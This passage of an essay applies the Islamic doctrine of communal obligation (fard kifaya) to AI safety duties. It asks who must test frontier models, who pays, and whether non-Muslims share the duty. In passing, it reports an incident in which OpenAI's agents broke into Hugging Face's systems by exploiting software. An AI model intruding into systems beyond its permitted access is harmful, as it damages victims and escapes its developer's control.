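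Signing the letter fulfils more of the duty for some people than for others. For a junior engineer with no say over her company's plans, signing is like the old man on the riverbank calling for help. It may be most of what she can do about the pace of the whole industry, although she still has to do her own work honestly. But the signatories also include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who can direct money and staff and stop some projects.

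Developers can fairly answer that no company can produce an international agreement. If the task is to set the pace for every frontier developer at once, asking governments to organise it is a sensible way to begin, just as a town under attack needs somebody to organise its defence.

That excuses them only from the part they cannot do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that he would like AI companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Companies could work out how to verify one another's pauses, let inspectors test the methods on their systems, and publish what they learn. They could also say in advance what they would do if their rivals agreed to do the same. None of this needs a treaty, and the leaders who signed are among the few people who can order it.

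Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that Anthropic welcomed the agreement on the need for such tools, OpenAI hoped to contribute to government-led work, Meta declined to comment and Google had not replied. Anthropic and OpenAI expressed support but did not offer to do a particular job. OpenAI later paused some training of models it meant to release while it strengthened its security, losing time and money. The pause concerned the safety of its own systems, but it shows that a developer can sometimes stop without waiting for everyone else.

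Signing may even increase what a person owes. Schulman thought the letter would help create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of the problem and knows that the others know. That helps people coordinate, but it also means that a chief scientist who signed a warning that companies may lose control of their systems cannot later say he had not thought about it. He also cannot assume that another signatory is dealing with the problem, since he knows only that they signed.

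### Who pays when everyone shares the duty?

A critic could say that making AI safety everybody's duty suits the developers very well, because they keep the profits while public laboratories test the models, governments pay for inspectors, and other businesses strengthen their defences. In the Hugging Face case, other organisations did have to take on work. Hugging Face had to investigate and repair its systems, the maker of the software the agents exploited had to help fix it, and METR provided its staff's time without a fee.

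The critic could also cite OpenAI's account of the incident, in which the company calls the intrusion a "warning shot" for the world as well as for itself and says that the risks require the whole industry's attention. That is probably true, because others will soon have models that can do similar things. It is also a convenient claim for OpenAI, whose agents carried out the intrusion, although the company accepted that its models' behaviour had fallen well short of what it wanted.

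The duty would depend partly on capacity. Under the doctrine, people who can do more owe more, and a developer with the model, the staff and the computers can do far more than a member of the public. The developer also has duties that no one else can take over, such as keeping its own agents under control.

Capacity is a much weaker protection for work that others can do. Suppose a government builds an excellent laboratory that tests every new model at public expense. Under the first clause of the rule, the laboratory's work would free developers from doing the same tests. The more capable the laboratory became, the less developers would have to spend, and a rule based only on ability would give no grounds for objecting.

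In older rulings, jurists did not assume that the community had to pay for a communal duty. A Qur'an teacher's wages, for example, fell first on the pupil. By analogy, a developer that wants to sell a model should pay for testing it before taxpayers do. The public laboratory could still do the testing and charge the company.

Appointing someone to carry out a shared duty can make it binding on them. Illinois will require large developers to hire auditors, so the developers will pay for the audits but also choose who examines them. An auditor who hopes to keep a client may be reluctant to find much wrong. It might be better for every developer to pay a fee to the regulator, which would then choose the auditor. Developers would still cover the cost, and other people would have more reason to rely on the results.

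The critic can reply that companies also influence who gets appointed. The doctrine doesn't prevent a powerful company from persuading a legislature to give the expensive jobs to somebody else. In May 2026, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it. The group also claims that replacing state AI laws with a national rule would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, an estimate based on the group's own assumptions.

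The fard kifaya model gives a legislature some questions to ask before it agrees to shift a company's duties onto others. If a company says the public should pay for testing, the legislature can ask whether the company is unable to pay for it. If the company says outsiders should find the flaws in its models, those outsiders will need to know how much access they will get. And if the company's agents have already damaged someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did, an industry-wide duty to prepare for the next attack does not justify making the victim bear the cost of that damage.

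## Can an Islamic duty guide people who are not Muslims?

Most of the people who build and regulate frontier AI models are not Muslims. Islamic jurists wrote about the communal obligations of Muslims, and the punishment they described for neglecting one comes after death. Suppose two engineers at an American developer, a devout Muslim and an atheist, learn that nobody has tested a new model for a dangerous flaw. Either could run the test. The Muslim can ask what her religion requires of her, but the atheist may wonder why an Islamic duty should apply to him.

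### Who belongs to the community?

Jurists never explicitly defined the community that owes a communal obligation. Zulfiqar thinks they left this open on purpose, because in working out these duties they were also setting the boundaries of a moral community. When they used the duties to hold a divided society together, they put a person's Muslim identity above every other loyalty. Zulfiqar also found that jurists did not count non-Muslims among those who owed communal duties, although they did require rescuing anyone in danger when doing so was easy.

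Non-Muslims therefore appear in the doctrine mainly as people whom Muslims must help. Yaqeen Institute's *Does That Apply to Non-Muslims Too* (2020) explains that some rules, such as those on funeral rites, are only for Muslims, while general calls to charity and kindness cover everybody. This division is less clear in the older manuals. Al-Nawawī wrote in his *Minhāj* that Muslims need not wash a dead non-Muslim but, on the sounder view in his school, must shroud and bury one who had lived under Muslim protection. He also listed feeding and clothing needy "Muslims" as a communal obligation, and later commentators added non-Muslims under Muslim protection.

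Jurists generally agreed that Muslims killed in battle did not need the usual funeral rites. Unbelievers killed in battle did not receive them either, so the most faithful Muslims seemed to be treated the same as unbelievers. Zulfiqar describes how jurists looked for reasons to distinguish the two. Al-Māwardī argued that the Qur'an calls martyrs alive, and nobody can perform duties to the dead on the living. Al-Ghazālī argued that a martyr's blood is pure and replaces the water used to wash the body.

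A model that helps somebody make a nerve agent endangers everyone nearby, so it is easy to show that AI safety work should protect non-Muslims, but much harder to show that they have a duty to do that work.

### Do the law's detailed rules bind unbelievers?

Legal theorists debated whether God commands unbelievers only to believe or also to follow the detailed rules of the law, such as those on prayer and alms. Most Shafiʿi, Maliki and Hanbali theorists thought he commands both. They cited Qur'an 74:42–46, where people in hell say they are there because they did not pray, did not feed the poor and denied the Day of Judgement.

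Many Hanafi jurists in Central Asia disagreed. They saw little point in commanding an unbeliever to pray, because his prayer is not valid and he does not have to make up missed prayers if he converts. The other side replied that God also commands prayer from a man who has not yet washed for it, and that an unbeliever must believe before he prays just as this man must wash.

The disagreement was mainly about worship. Al-Sarakhsī, an eleventh-century Hanafi, wrote that everyone agreed the rules on punishments and transactions applied to unbelievers. Al-Qarāfī recalled reading, in a book he could no longer name, that even if the other rules applied to unbelievers, God never commanded them to fight in jihad. This exception matters because jurists worked out much of the doctrine of communal obligation from verses about fighting.

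If the wider view is right, the atheist engineer may share the duty to test the model. But the theorists were mostly discussing what someone like him would have to answer for after death. Their debate offers no reason to act that he would accept, and it doesn't authorize anyone to make him run a test.

### Whose work counts?

The Muslim engineer has a more practical question. If the atheist runs the test properly, is she free of the duty?

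The *Minhāj* offers a close comparison. Al-Nawawī's school held, on its sounder view, that the person who washes a dead Muslim needs no religious intention, so it is enough if a non-Muslim does it. Al-Nawawī added that a drowned man must still be washed, because the command was to wash him and nobody had yet done so.

The funeral prayer is different because it is an act of worship, which a non-Muslim cannot perform on behalf of Muslims. Medicine is an intermediate case, because the non-Muslim physicians in the towns al-Ghazālī complained about could treat the sick, but Islamic courts did not accept their evidence.

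Testing a model is more like washing the body. The result is the same whoever runs the test, and engineers today have no good reason to trust a competent colleague less because he is an atheist. If his work did not fulfill the duty, Muslims could be at fault for not doing a test he had already done.

### A duty for Muslims

People could use communal obligation in at least three ways: as a religious duty for Muslims, as a reason for Muslims to cooperate with others, or as a pattern for secular ethics and law. Each use needs its own argument. A ruling that binds Muslims would not bind an atheist, who could copy the pattern without accepting the ruling.

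The first use does not require anyone else's agreement. The Yaqeen Institute explains that Islam's framework of communal responsibility also guides Muslim communities living under non-Muslim legal systems, so the duty still applies to the engineer in California. It could also apply to officials in Muslim-majority countries and to managers of the Gulf state funds that have invested in frontier developers. A large investor can ask to see test results that a developer would not publish.

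A Muslim who hears AI safety called a communal obligation might wonder how literally to take the term. *What Do We Owe Others* reports Zulfiqar's observation that the traditional list of these duties is limited, and that most of them depend on people knowing of a specific need and being near it. Modern Muslims tend to use the term more loosely, for moral duties in general. The article's example, a wealthy Muslim woman who feeds a family whose children are starving in a migrant camp, fits the traditional pattern.

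"Make AI safe" does not identify a particular need or the people close enough to meet it. "Find out before Friday whether this model reveals the nerve agent recipe" comes much closer to doing both, and an engineer would know whether she was one of the people who could do it. A preacher who wants the duty to bind in the older sense would have to describe the task about this narrowly.

### Cooperation with non-Muslims

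Muslims also have religious reasons to work with people who do not share their faith. Qur'an 5:2 tells believers to help one another in goodness and piety, and not in sin and aggression. Just before this, it warns them not to let hatred of the people who had barred them from the Sacred Mosque drive them to aggression. The verse is therefore at least partly about how to treat hostile outsiders, though the command to help one another could be about cooperation among Muslims alone.

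The Hilf al-Fudul, a pact made in Mecca before Islam, is a clearer precedent. According to the traditional story, a Yemeni merchant sold goods to al-ʿĀṣ ibn Wāʾil, a powerful Meccan who then refused to pay. The merchant had no clan in the city to defend him. Several clans met and swore to stand with anyone wronged in Mecca, local or stranger, until he got what he was owed. They then made al-ʿĀṣ return the goods.

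Muhammad took part in the pact as a young man, years before he became a prophet. He reportedly said later that he would not trade his part in it for a herd of red camels, which were especially valuable, and that even under Islam he would answer a call to honour it. He approved of the pact even though its members were not Muslims and had not made it for Islamic reasons.

The pact supports cooperation, but it does not show that non-Muslims owe communal obligations, because its members were bound by an oath. An agreement among AI developers would bind them in the same way. A Muslim engineer would see keeping it as part of her religious duty, while an atheist would simply be keeping a promise.

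Al-ʿĀṣ had not sworn an oath, but the clans were strong enough to make him give way. Developers who agreed to contain their systems could put similar pressure on a developer that refused to join, but only if they controlled something it needed, such as computing power.

For some tasks, Muslims may be obliged to seek cooperation. Legal theorists held that if people can fulfil an obligation only by doing something else, they must do that too, provided they are able. If the Muslim engineer cannot examine the model without the atheist's password, she has to ask him for it. A Muslim government with a duty to prevent dangerous systems from escaping would have to negotiate with other countries, because most of those systems are abroad.

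Mohammad Fadel makes a broader argument for state action in *Islamic Law, Collective Obligations and Pursuing a Just Global Order* (2024). He argues that capitalism's "creative destruction" keeps the world in a state of "abnormality" that traditional Islamic jurisprudence is inadequate to handle. He thinks communal obligations are a promising way to manage the resulting crises, including poverty and inequality, if jurists keep adapting the law with democratic government and the public good in mind. Muslim-majority states could then play a pivotal part in making the global order fairer.

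AI could easily count as another such upheaval, though this extends Fadel's argument. His reason for Muslim-majority states to lead does not give an American regulator a reason to follow them. His condition about democracy is also hard to meet, since Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have invested heavily in AI, are monarchies.

### A pattern for secular ethics and law

The atheist engineer could also accept the structure of the duty without its theology. Some parts would survive this better than others:

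| Part of the doctrine | Without the theology |
| --- | --- |
| Everyone who could have acted is at fault if nobody does | Survives, though a law or code would have to give the fault consequences |
| The duty lapses once enough people have acted | Survives |
| The duty becomes individual when only one person can perform it | Survives |
| Religious intention | Lost, though some duties never required it |
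| Reward from God | Lost |
| Punishment after death | Lost |

A duty can still be useful without religious intention. Al-Qarāfī pointed out that a man who repays a debt without a thought for God has still repaid it, though he earns no reward. In that case, jurists themselves separated completing an act from pleasing God by it. Testing an AI model is useful for much the same reason as repaying a debt, even if the tester cares only about her salary. Losing divine reward and punishment is more serious, since human institutions can respond only to failures they discover.

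German law already works partly like fard kifaya. Anyone who fails to give necessary help in an accident or emergency, when it is reasonable to expect it of them, can go to prison for up to a year. In 2016 a pensioner collapsed in the lobby of a bank in Essen, and several customers stepped past or over him to use the cash machines before somebody called for help. He later died. A court fined three of the customers, who said they had taken him for a homeless man sleeping. It held under secular law that each of them should have checked on him.

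In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Islamic Ethics*, Elmahjub (2023) gives another reason to look beyond Western sources. He argues that the debate about AI ethics has drawn mainly on Western ideas, and that ethical standards for AI should be pluralist. His central concept is *maslaha*, or the good, which he thinks Islamic thought can interpret in terms of either consequences or duties. This is a good case for including Islamic ideas in the discussion, but it does not show that communal obligation is the right one to adopt. People who welcome many traditions will still have to choose when those traditions' rules conflict.

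### Does borrowing ruin the concept?

A Muslim critic may object that a communal obligation without God is only advice. A Muslim engineer believes she will answer to God if nobody tests the model. If a company puts the same rule in its staff handbook, an atheist can ignore it as he ignores minor office rules.

The handbook has less authority, but a legislature or professional body could give the rule some authority. Several of the jurists' arguments would also still apply. For example, al-Ghazālī's objection to orders addressed to an unnamed "someone" applies equally to a law requiring "someone" to test a model.

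Translation may also distort the idea. Zulfiqar (2022), in *The Dominion of Rights, the Resistance of Duties*, argues that colonial rule replaced a way of thinking based on duties with one based on rights, leaving former colonies trying to express duty-based rules in the language of rights. He cites the Ghanaian philosopher Kwasi Wiredu, who warned that an idea can make sense in a foreign language but be incoherent in one's own.

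Zulfiqar gives the example of a man who wanted to join the fighting on the Byzantine frontier although his father had forbidden it. A medieval jurist told him that other fighters could be found, but only he could fulfil his duties to his parents. The jurist's point was about who could be replaced, which people can easily miss if they describe the case as a clash between the son's right to enlist and his father's right to stop him.

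This is a good reason not to turn communal obligation into a "right to safe AI", which would specify what people should receive but not who must provide it. It is a weaker reason not to borrow the idea as a duty. An atheist can understand why the son should stay at home, and could use the same reasoning to decide which engineer should run a test and which should finish work that only she can do.

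Zulfiqar also offers some support for wider use. He describes Islamic law as prescriptive for Muslims but "aspirational for humanity as a whole", and regrets missed chances to pursue values that different traditions reach by different routes. Jewish law, for example, has a very close parallel to a communal obligation becoming individual. A high priest must normally stay away from dead bodies, even those of his parents, but if he finds a corpse with nobody else to bury it, he must bury it himself.

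### Do secular ideas already do the work?

A secular critic may instead conclude from the Essen case that the Arabic term might add only confusion, since German law can already punish people for stepping past a dying man and philosophers already have theories of shared responsibility.

The German law, however, applies only once there is an accident or emergency, and an untested model on a developer's computers is not obviously either. Muslim jurists also applied communal obligation to needs that arise long before an emergency, such as training physicians before anyone falls ill.

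The critic can answer that modern states meet such needs with taxes and public agencies, but that works only once a legislature has noticed the need and given someone the job. The atheist and his colleague are worried about a test that nobody has assigned. The critic would be right that they could write a rule for it without mentioning Islam, saying that everyone who can run or arrange a necessary test must make sure that somebody does. But they would then have to decide what to do when each of them reasonably believes the other has run the test, a case that al-Qarāfī and al-Isnawī had worked through by the fourteenth century.
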